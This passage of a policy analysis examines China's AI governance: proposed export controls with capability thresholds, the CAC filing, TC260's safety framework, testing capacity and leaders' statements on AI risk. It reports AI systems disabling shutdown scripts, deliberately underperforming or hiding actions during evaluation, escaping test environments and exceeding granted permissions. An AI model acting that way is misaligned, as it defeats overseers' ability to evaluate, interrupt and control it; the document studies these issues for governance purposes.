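The spokesperson gave two reasons for listing AI technologies, and Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reported both in English. The first is to keep the technology safe and under control, because "non-state actors or malicious entities" could threaten the security of China and humanity if they obtained AI that writes and modifies attack code by itself. The second is to encourage open-source development and international cooperation. The ministry therefore offers automatic licences and promises extra help with exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization,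 a body that Beijing promotes.

In the Chinese text, the ministry also says it wants to prevent the risks of *jishu shikong* (技术失控, "technology getting out of control") and improper spread. *Jishu shikong* could refer to people losing control of an AI system, or to the Chinese state losing control of a technology that others want. The rest of the Q&A supports both readings.

Chinese commentators stress the second. 南风窗 describes the proposal as the start of a phase in which "technological sovereignty" comes first. A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01 welcomes it as a sign that China now has advantages worth guarding and can answer American controls with its own. ChinaTalk sorts the entries by motive, with large models, chips and computing clusters mainly under intellectual property protection, cyber capabilities and sensitive training data mainly under state security, and agents in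 between.

Several entries have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The ministries would also restrict exports of software that translates between Chinese and China's ethnic minority languages, and ban exports of certain highly accurate tools for detecting synthetic media in cross-border data. People abroad could use such detectors to defend themselves against AI-enabled fraud.

### Objections, and where the proposal stands

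Much of the criticism is about uncertainty. The Straits Times expected the draft to unsettle an industry that already faces strict content controls and possible American sanctions, and hold back companies training ever larger models. In September 2026 Alibaba had announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and it would need licences to transfer any of them abroad. The ministry answers that its list is precise and limited and that most AI technology would remain free to export.

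Colville uses the case of DeepInfer to show how hard the list is to apply. DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes models run more efficiently, four days after the announcement. It speeds up a model that ranked first on a popular usage leaderboard, so it might count as core technology of a top-ten model. But that depends on whether officials accept that leaderboard, and nobody outside the government knows whether they do.

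He also objects on principle that the ministries have increased central control over a community that prefers to govern itself through open publication and peer review. He thinks the priority for now is to monitor open-source releases rather than obstruct them, but that the ministries could later use the same mechanism to delay or block one. Even an automatic licence may take time. China has used such licences for imported goods since 2004, and companies usually wait ten working days for one, but there is no procedure yet for technology.

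Catastrophic risk raises the opposite objection. Publication is the one kind of export that nobody can reverse, yet the ministry proposes to approve it almost on request for every model on the restricted list. A company that wanted to install the same model for a single hospital in Malaysia might have to wait for an ordinary licence. The ministry could answer that a licence for one customer is pointless once everyone has the weights, but that is a reason to be more careful before publication.

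Public comments closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin wrote that the scope of the listed technologies and of the duty to register was still unsettled. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on the promised automatic licences until the final rules appear.

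### A model of 2.5 trillion parameters

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, using 3 × 10^25 operations. It plans to offer a chatbot in China and then publish the weights.

For the first few months, engineers use the model inside the company, and no rule requires them to tell anyone. The company then prepares its large-model filing for the CAC, which includes keyword lists, question banks and test accounts. Officials question the model, ask for some changes and approve the chatbot. The rules and the process are the same for models of any size.

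The company then prepares to publish the weights. The model is below the compute threshold but above the parameter limit, so its weights count as a restricted technology. Under the temporary rules, the company registers the release, although the form doesn't suit a public release, which has no single recipient, destination or price. If the ministries adopt the draft as it stands, the company will apply for an automatic licence before publishing.

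Even if the model were also very good at finding flaws in software, the company could probably publish it. That ability has its own entry on the restricted list, but the promise of automatic licences for open-source releases covers the whole AI part of the list.

The answer changes only if the model can write malware that evades detection, escape from test environments or copy itself, at success rates above the official thresholds. The draft bans the export of such technology and offers no automatic licence for it. A company lawyer might argue that the entry covers purpose-built hacking systems, not general models with those abilities. Ding and Anderson report weaker offensive abilities in new models from Tencent and Moonshot, which suggests that some developers may be unwilling to rely on that argument.

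Even then, the outcome depends on the company's own judgement, because the company tests the model, decides which entry applies and files the report. If it removes the skill before publishing the model, a buyer or hacker may be able to restore the skill with further training.

| Concern | CAC filing | Export draft |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden political answers | Tested by the company and by officials | No |
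| Size and training compute | No | Decides whether the company needs a licence |
| Writing and spreading malware unaided | Not in the published tests | Banned from export, on the company's own assessment |
| Help with a biological weapon | At most as a forbidden answer | No AI entry |
| Behaviour during training and internal use | No | No |
| Changes that others make to the published weights | Only if someone offers the result to the Chinese public | No |

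The gap on biology is surprising because the same announcement deals with dangerous pathogens. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), another law firm's guide, lists a proposed ban on exporting certain techniques for modifying and enhancing pathogens. The ban is in the biomedical part, which covers laboratory methods, and none of the AI entries covers a model that could help someone use those techniques. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do harm.

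### Capability thresholds from a trade ministry

Announcement 48 weakens the argument that Beijing is unlikely ever to regulate AI by what a model can do. The draft sets numbers for planning, tool use and attack code, and proposes a ban that covers self-replication. TC260 dropped self-replication from the filing requirements in 2024, but it now appears in a document that companies must consult before they send technology abroad.

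Announcement 48 is much weaker evidence of whether the CAC's filing can change. The ministries rely on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on importing and exporting technology, which give them no authority over a model that stays in China. The announcement does not mention the filing, and the commerce ministry did not sign the Interim Measures. Neither system would cover an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

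The thresholds also reflect a concern with competition. A model needs a licence if it ranks in the world's top ten, so a dangerous model that falls to eleventh place may no longer need one. The ministry has likewise promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That is reasonable for protecting a lead, but it is a poor rule for dangerous capabilities, because a model that can shut down a hospital's network does not become safer when better models appear.

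Commercial and safety motives often lead to the same rule. If the ministry keeps a strong model's weights in China to protect Alibaba's investment, it also keeps them from criminals abroad. The two motives conflict over open weights, because China's commercial strategy favors wide distribution while safety calls for caution. The draft puts distribution first for the strongest general models, but its ban on autonomous malware puts safety first and is the best evidence that the ministries had more than trade in mind.

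The CAC could use the parameter limit from this work to decide which services need harder tests, and TC260 could turn the entry on malicious code into tests for the filing. The thresholds would then apply to services in China as well as sales abroad, but still not to models that developers keep in the laboratory.

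## Whether Chinese regulators can measure dangerous capabilities

If the CAC copied the export draft's thresholds into its own filing process, someone would have to determine which models cross them. Officials can read a parameter count off a form, but a model's measured success rate at writing malware depends on how hard the tester tried. Under the export draft, the tester is the company that wants to export the model.

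### What a regulator needs to run a test, or to check one

A test for a dangerous capability has to draw out a model's best performance, which takes more access than CAC officials now get through their test accounts on a finished service. Evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards, tools for it to use, and enough computing power for hundreds of attempts. Once a model's weights are published, any Chinese institute can download it and train the refusals away without asking the developer, but by then withholding approval no longer keeps the model from anyone.

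The evaluators must be able to carry out the attack, or at least recognise one that works. Staffing is a bigger obstacle than money. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. It estimates that a large developer could match them for about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the expected cost of training a leading model. It also reports that people at AI companies said most of the burden would be complexity and personnel.

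A regulator also needs a threshold set before the test, so that nobody can dispute it afterwards, and a facility that can contain the model. Kimi K3 got out of the British institute's test environment, even though the institute specialises in this work.

Officials could save effort by checking a company's results instead of producing their own, but a spot check can prove very little. Suppose a developer reports that its model never completes a certain break-in, and officials repeat the test 20 times without a success. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts would still fail all 20 about two-thirds of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Officials would need about 150 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 2 percent. Even that conclusion depends on the model performing as well as it can during the test, which evaluators can no longer assume.

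Chinese specialists know that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. A January 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found that testing is harder for AI than in older fields such as network and data security, and that traditional management methods fit AI poorly. No one else has solved the problem either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still has separate sections on assessing loss-of-control risk and on secure facilities for evaluation.

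### Loss of control in the three versions of the Framework

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version lists risks and countermeasures, and the versions together are the best official record of which dangers Chinese regulators think they should look for.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) dealt mainly with flaws in AI technology and dangers in its use, and treated loss of control as a future possibility. TC260 could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Only four months before the framework came out, the committee had left self-replication out of its draft standard for the filing.

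Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. TC260 now described a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, after which an AI might acquire resources and seek power. It also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its governing principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the countermeasures, which say that people should keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers should build circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

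The committee also wrote about weapons in more detail than before. It warned that extremists and terrorists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through AI systems that search and summarise documents, and it told developers to keep such sensitive data out of training. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the passages on extreme risks one of the most important changes in the new version. Sheehan and Singer call the treatment of open models unsatisfying, because the only proposed remedy for flaws that spread from them is stronger assessment. They also expect control of political content to remain a top priority among the nearly thirty risks.

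TC260 also recommended setting up an AI safety assessment system, and several of its countermeasures would depend on one. For example, regulators would need to test whether a shutdown button works on a model that resists, because an inspector can confirm only that the company has installed it.

On 14 September 2026 TC260 released version 3.0. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre among the drafters, who worked under the CAC's guidance. Part of the 2024 scenario has now reportedly happened. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" as one of four flaws in present-day models, alongside hallucination. A box gives examples from industry reports. One model kept working after a user ordered it to shut down, by altering or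 disabling the shutdown script. Others noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some broke out of isolation into real outside systems to raise their test scores.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations and people's ability to interrupt a model. This admission is notable because TC260's own standard lets a chatbot qualify on a few thousand questions. A model that can recognise when it is being tested may score well only because it recognised the test.

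### Self-improving AI, risk grades and agents

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise by themselves and improve recursively. Neither earlier version seems to have had this sentence. Recursive improvement means that an AI system helps to build a better one, which then helps to build a better one still. TC260 says that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

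The sentence concerns work inside the laboratory, which the CAC's rules exempt. The preface describes trends and sets no requirements for companies. In its statement of principles, TC260 promises to study "consensus" guidelines on catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that it has not settled on any.

Appendix 1 contains principles for grading risks. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, reports five grades. TC260 had already introduced grading principles in version 2.0, according to SESEC, although OhmyNews presents the grades as new. The grade depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how many people use it. Each sector's regulator is supposed to adapt the scheme to its own field.

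The level of intelligence is the nearest thing in the Framework to a capability threshold, but someone would have to measure it before regulators could grade it. The other two factors, setting and scale, describe the product more than the model. A hospital's diagnostic assistant with millions of users would score high on both, while a hacking agent that twenty engineers use inside a company would score high only on intelligence, unless regulators also treated a laboratory as a sensitive setting.

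Appendix 2 is a framework for managing AI agents, which OhmyNews compares to a personnel department. The operator gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve high-risk operations. When retiring an agent, the operator withdraws its credentials and ends any processes still running. According to the main text, these measures are needed because attackers may hijack an agent's credentials, poison the tools it calls or corrupt its stored memory, and because an agent may misread its instructions even when there is no attacker.

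Regulators could check most of these controls now, without measuring any dangerous capability. An inspector can see whether an office assistant has permission to delete the company's database. The controls also limit the damage from a fairly capable agent, since an agent without a password to the power grid has to steal one first. But a skilled enough agent may get around its permissions, as an OpenAI agent did in September 2026. How much an operator can rely on permissions therefore depends on the agent's skill, which regulators would still have to test.

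### How guidance could bind

Companies are not legally required to follow the Framework. In a state television interview (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He added that companies that follow it voluntarily will earn more trust from customers.

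This informal route is plausible because the filing process already works informally. Officials treat a recommended standard as a minimum, and they use test accounts to ask questions that no published rule lists. A provincial office could ask a developer how its agents follow Appendix 2, and a company that wanted quick approval would probably answer, but another province might never ask.

The formal route to measuring dangerous capabilities is through standards. Four months after the first Framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. By the autumn of 2025, some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0 of the Framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework with the voluntary risk guidance of NIST, the American standards agency, but expect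 China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster.

The record supports them on speed, but it offers less evidence about which parts of the Framework will become binding. Labelling serves the CAC's old purpose of controlling what people see online, and a company can comply by adding a mark to an image. The passages on shutdown, weapons knowledge and self-replication have not yet led to comparable requirements. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the Framework is rewritten each year partly so that the CAC can keep its influence over AI policy through TC260.

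### The agent policy and the mandatory standard

Guidance has come closest to imposing a duty in the case of AI agents. Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) records that the CAC, the state planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents on 8 May 2026. In Sinocism's translation, agents are systems "with autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This definition is based on what a system can do by itself and does not mention public opinion.

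The three bodies name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They say developers should get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say. Reuters reports these points as requirements, but lawyers writing on the legal site Mondaq describe the text as a policy document that shows where regulation is heading. Its title, "implementation opinions", supports the lawyers' reading. To fine a developer, an agency would have to find the duty in some other rule.

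The policy does point towards binding rules. According to *chinas first policy framework for ai* (2026), a blog with a translation, the three bodies support mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public safety. The four named are all places where people use agents, and they don't include an AI company's own laboratory, where an agent with unusual abilities would first run.

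China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which would bind companies, unlike the May policy. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a longer version of the Reuters report, quotes Brian Tse, founder of the research group Concordia AI, as saying the national standard would be the world's first. Nobody has published its text, so the best clues to its content are the related documents that Chinese bodies have been writing.

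- SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026) describes a proposed standard on how agents handle data. Where an agent works with critical infrastructure or state bodies, or performs high-risk operations automatically, a second person may have to verify its actions.
- A report covered in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia AI's newsletter, proposes eight standards on agents, six of them for the next year or two. They include one on security testing. The newsletter finds that the report deals mostly with near-term problems such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, with some measures that would also help against loss of control.
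- In June 2026 Xinhua's website and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published a guide that sorts office assistants and similar agents into five security levels. Assessors review documents, inspect settings and try to break in.

The June guide's levels rate how well an agent is protected, which is easily confused with how dangerous it is. An agent at the top level can withstand sophisticated attackers and keeps full records, but the level doesn't measure what the agent could do to somebody else's network. A company could earn the top level for an agent that is also an excellent hacker. The guide also calls for ideological review in government uses and recommends a trusted store of knowledge to keep answers reliable, for which the news agency proposes its own archive.

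Penetration testing is still an advance on the filing's question banks, because the tester attacks a working system and observes the result. Capability tests need people with the same skills. TC260's working group on AI safety is large enough to write standards for such tests. More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations met in Shanghai in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposals, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

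### The industry ministry's benchmark

On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is under the industry ministry, invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for AI models. It argued that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standard platform for compliance testing.

Chen reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories and have six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The national standard for the CAC's filing also has 31 risks in five categories, so the two lists are very likely the same. The industry ministry seems to be building a better way to measure what the CAC already asks about.

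The new benchmark is better than the filing standard in one respect. The centre plans to automatically feed models many unusual inputs and to try jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its own safeguards. The filing standard does not require jailbreak testing. A model that passes the new benchmark would be harder to talk into giving forbidden answers, including a bomb recipe. But none of the benchmark's six dimensions covers cyberattacks, biological weapons or autonomous action.

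### Who can test in China

The United States and Britain set up government institutes that test advanced models for abilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), based on dozens of interviews, Singer, Elmgren and Guest find that it mainly represents China in international discussions, and suspect that the government backed it largely to have a seat at international meetings. The association links existing institutions in a network centred on Tsinghua University and does not appear to be built to test models itself. Even its international role may be passing to the World AI Cooperation Organization, as Geopolitechs expects.

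Singer and colleagues name three of its members that run tests: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government backing. Their tests range from answers that harm the national image to whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, so the same institutions already test for both content and dangerous capabilities. Singer and colleagues say the quality and nature of the work are sometimes unclear. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's evaluation system for the most serious risks lagged behind the American one.

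Cybersecurity is probably where skilled staff are easiest to find. Zerkalo, an Azerbaijani news site, reports that 251 teams from 151 organisations took part in Chinese national trials of AI for network defence, where they looked for software flaws and suspicious behaviour by agents. The source is weak and the trials were about defence, but a team that can find flaws with an AI system can also judge how well the system finds them. Comparable evidence for biology is missing. Biological tests need people who know which steps in growing a pathogen are hard, and most of them work in laboratories with no connection to AI regulation.

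### What the published tests found

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published the broadest Chinese evaluation, along with the risk framework that Zhang and colleagues want to build into the filing. Its researchers tested Chinese and American models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. They rated models in the green zone fit for routine use, while models past the yellow line needed stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model passed the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment.

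No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most models stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said a firmer conclusion would take more detailed work.

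That last result is awkward for an approval system because a capability test can end with "we cannot rule it out", whereas a content test always ends in a percentage. The regulator then needs a rule about who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the dangerous capability is absent, it has a reason to pay for the longer study. Otherwise the public bears the risk, because an inconclusive test works as a pass.

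The findings on cyberattack have also become outdated quickly. In July 2026, Concordia AI launched a second version of its platform for monitoring the risks of leading models. According to the headline of its August update in the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The headline does not show which models or countries were involved, but it is consistent with the warning from Tencent's chief AI scientist that models' cyber abilities were becoming strong enough to do harm. An official who approved a model in late 2026 based on the laboratory's 2025 results would be relying on measurements of much weaker systems.

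Foreign evaluators have also supplied some of the evidence, as British testers did for Kimi K3. Chinese officials may learn about a Chinese model's most worrying behaviour from a foreign government's report.

### What developers disclose

Companies know the most about their own models but publish little of what they know. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, was reported to have found that nine of the 857 Chinese models it counted, about 1 percent, had a published safety result at launch.

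The 857 total must include many small models and minor variants that nobody would test for weapons knowledge, so the share among the strongest twenty or thirty could be a good deal higher. A "safety result" may also mean a content score. Companies can also test without publishing, as DeepSeek has reportedly done for self-replication and hacking. Colville reports that ByteDance expanded its safety testing in the autumn of 2026. Every company that completes the large-model filing also gives the authorities a self-assessment that the public never sees.

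Undisclosed testing methods are a bigger problem for dangerous capabilities than for political content. If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer, any user can notice and report it. But nobody outside a company can tell how hard its staff tried to get a model to write working attack code unless the company publishes its method. Regulators who received only a score couldn't tell either.

Reuters notes that Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, and that they envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing and auditing open models. In version 3.0, TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot repair every copy. Together, these criticisms make a fair case for independent tests before publication, but TC260 does not draw that conclusion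 in its list of risks.

### How much of this reaches the approval decision

Very little of this testing capacity has any known connection with the moment when the CAC accepts or delays a service.

| Body | Position | What it tests | Announced role in the CAC's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial cyberspace offices | Part of the CAC's system | Answers given by a finished service | Question the service before launch |
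| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Under the industry ministry | Content, attack code, agents' behaviour | None |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Under the industry ministry | 31 risks, once its benchmark exists | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Non-profit research institute | Seven areas of frontier risk | None, though Zhang and colleagues propose one |
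| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed research institute | Safety, including some catastrophic risks | None |
| Concordia AI | Independent research group | Risk indices for leading models | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of institutions | Nothing itself | None |

"None" in the last column may be too strong for the state institutes. Lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC had outsourced some of its testing to agencies they could not name, and the academy under the industry ministry would be an obvious candidate. But even if its staff use some of the test accounts, they are testing a finished product against a list of 31 risks.

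The CAC's own technical staff admit to gaps in testing under the existing system. Wang Zhiwei, a division chief at the Data and Technology Support Centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). The filing standard already obliges companies to check their training data and look for backdoors, so Wang evidently does not think these checks are enough. He did not mention tests for hacking or weapons capabilities.

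In the same report Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described an assessment system with three layers, in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators re-examine a sample. This would also be a sensible design for assessing dangerous capabilities. The industry ministry's institutes and the Shanghai laboratory could verify the results, and the CAC would need only enough expertise to choose the sample and read the reports. At present the system rests on guidance, and third-party verification is optional for the filing. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost no company hired an outside assessor for it.

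Interpreting the reports would still take judgement that the CAC may not have. If a laboratory told a provincial office that a model had completed six of ten stages of an attack, officials would have to decide whether to hold the service back, ask for stronger safeguards or let it through. The CAC has pass marks and years of practice for judging political answers, but the only official thresholds for attack skills are in the commerce ministry's draft, and they are for controlling exports.

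The CAC's leaders seem to see the danger. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over leading models that bypass test environments and attack real systems, and according to the headline of a Concordia AI briefing that month, the regulator also flagged biological risks. The quickest way to act on these warnings would be for TC260 to revise the filing standard to require companies to have an approved institute run a short list of capability tests, starting with cyberattack, where China has the most testers. The mandatory standard on agents could do the same with more legal force. Its effect would depend heavily on whether its drafters require a developer to find out what an agent can do, or only to write down what it is allowed to do.

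## Whether China's leaders treat catastrophic AI risk as a security priority

TC260 could add hacking tests to the filing standard on its own authority. But a provincial official would hesitate to block a famous company's best model over a hacking score unless he expected Beijing to back him. People who believe China can redirect its approval system are therefore counting on the Party's leaders to decide that dangerous capabilities matter about as much as forbidden opinions. Xi Jinping and his ministers have talked about AI risk often since 2025, though much of what they said concerns other dangers.

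### How a danger becomes a priority

In 2014 Xi introduced a doctrine of national security that has since grown to cover food, data, the economy and many other fields. Its foundation is political security, meaning the Party's hold on power. The American political scientist Greitens (2025) calls Xi's approach to governance "securitized". So many issues now count as security matters that the label is a poor guide to how hard officials will work on any one of them.

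A leader's speech or a Party decision usually comes first, but what officials do afterwards is a better guide to whether a danger is a priority. Planners copy the wording into the five-year plan, and each ministry applies it to its own work. The State Council, China's cabinet, may add the danger to its emergency plans. Regulators then write binding rules, and some agency becomes answerable when things go wrong. Making an agency answerable probably changes behaviour the most, because an official who could lose his post over an accident has a reason to refuse approval.

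Content control took almost five years to get from the Party's first moves against ByteDance in 2017 to the algorithm rules of March 2022, and the CAC has been responsible for what AI systems tell the public ever since. TC260 first wrote about loss of control in September 2024, so at the same pace, binding rules on it would arrive in 2029. Regulators have become faster since 2022, but they were building on a registry and an agency that already dealt with online content.

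The choice of lead agency also shows what leaders want from a policy. In Singer and Sheehan's history, the science ministry led from 2017 to early 2020, when the leaders wanted investment and the CAC played a marginal role. The CAC then dominated until late 2022, and after ChatGPT the state planner joined it as a lead agency. No agency clearly leads on catastrophic risk. In 2026 the CAC, the state planner and the ministries of state security, commerce and foreign affairs all spoke about AI security, but they often meant different things by the term.

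### Three dangers behind one word

When Chinese officials talk about the *anquan* of AI, they may mean political security, since enemies or careless users could use AI to spread rumours, stir up anger and weaken the Party. They may mean protection against foreign AI, since American models could find flaws in Chinese networks and foreign apps could send Chinese data abroad. Or they may mean protection against China's own models, which could help criminals or act against their developers' intentions.

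Different security concerns about AI call for different remedies. The CAC's existing content tests serve political security. A government worried about foreign AI defends its networks, blocks foreign services and builds stronger models at home, which could increase the danger from its own models. Only a concern about China's own models gives an official a reason to hold back a Chinese model because of what it can do.

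These concerns overlap. If foreign criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack a Chinese hospital, officials could treat the attack as a foreign threat or as a failure to restrain the model.

### Plans and speeches up to July 2026

The State Council included AI security in its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, so officials evidently thought AI could cause an emergency on a national scale. They did not specify what kind, so the plan could cover a forged video that started a bank run or an AI agent that shut down a power grid. Emergency plans deal mainly with preparation, warning and response, so officials would need some other legal basis to keep a model off the market.

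Two months later the Politburo, the Party's top body of about two dozen leaders, held a study session on AI. At these sessions an expert lectures, then Xi speaks, and ministries treat his remarks as instructions. According to the official summary, Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. He asked for laws, policies, application norms and ethical principles, and for the monitoring, warning and emergency response that Zhang, Kodama and colleagues cite. But more of the summary is about becoming self-reliant in chips and software and putting AI to use.

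Ministries took up the instruction. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, listed laws, policies, application norms and ethics in the same order and promised AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). The state planner had promised in March to speed up "an AI safety risk prevention and control framework", which Concordia AI's newsletter, in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), found slightly more specific than the planner's brief reference the year before.

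The strongest statement by a leader came in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Xi said that the authorities should pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks and that AI should "always remain under human control", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Both risk terms match TC260's Framework, which counts harm to employment as a derivative risk, as Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The match suggests that Xi's speechwriters had read the committee's work. Intrinsic risks can arise in any model, wherever its developer is based, so his remark covers Chinese models as well as American ones.

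However, "human control" has other uses in Chinese diplomacy. MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, collected official Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The collection includes Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. It also quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". Chinese diplomats were warning foreigners about runaway AI a year before TC260 first wrote about it, and those warnings put no new duties on Chinese developers.

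After Xi's speech, other ministries adopted the phrase. The commerce ministry used it in October to justify its draft export controls. A week later Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, told American visitors that the two countries should jointly ensure that AI stays under human control, Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The ministries evidently regard the phrase as the approved line, and each has attached it to work it was already doing.

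### The regulator and the spy chief in September

On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about models that break out of test environments. Reuters reported this as a warning about frontier models in general, and it came weeks after Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from the British test environment. Wang may have had American incidents in mind, such as the one in July when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Even so, the warning is the best evidence that the CAC, which runs the filing, worries about behaviour that the filing does not test.

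An expert commentary on the CAC's website goes further. The writer explains the Framework's principle of preventing loss of control as a guard against risks to human survival, and refers to a scenario of AI "breaking loose". The writer does not speak for the leadership, but the CAC was willing to publish the idea.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin had different worries. His ministry is China's main civilian intelligence agency, and Greitens finds that it has become more prominent under Xi. On 13 September Chen published a long article on AI in *中国网信*, a magazine on internet affairs. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告* (2026), from a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, describes it as Beijing's highest-level and most detailed statement on AI risk so far. It may well be the most detailed, but Xi had spoken two months earlier. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on a Chinese financial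 news site, reproduces much of the text. Chen lists six risks:

- Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours.
- AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier, as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber show.
- Foreign spies collect secrets with AI, and careless Chinese users send sensitive data to foreign services.
- Certain countries use their lead in AI to deny others the technology.
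- Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and outdated laws strain social governance.
- AI is changing warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Chen put political security first, citing the scale of AI use in China, where AI products had more than 500 million users by June 2026. His list does not include loss of control. He comes closest to describing a danger in software that Chinese people run themselves when he warns about OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, known in China as "lobsters", which outsiders can hijack.

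Five months earlier, in April, he had written about threats to China in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) gives his six categories as foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the great power technology contest. AI was not a separate category, but it was the subject of his whole September article. Still, the September article's points about rumours, stolen secrets and denied technology largely describe how AI affects threats he had already named, as one would expect from a ministry whose job is to catch spies and protect Party rule.

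His remedies fit the same pattern. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) that he wants firmer Party leadership, better warning of risks, regular safety guidance and a platform for supervising AI safety. He also wants more research on chips, development software and applications, so part of his response to AI risk is to develop more Chinese AI. Officials could use a supervision platform to collect the results of capability tests, but a system for tracking political rumours would better match the risks he lists.

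Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, concluded that Beijing approaches AI safety as a confrontation and will not give up data sovereignty or political security for an international agreement. World Journal relays his comments from the New York Times. His conclusion fits Chen's article well, but it fits the remarks of Xi and Wang Lihong less well.

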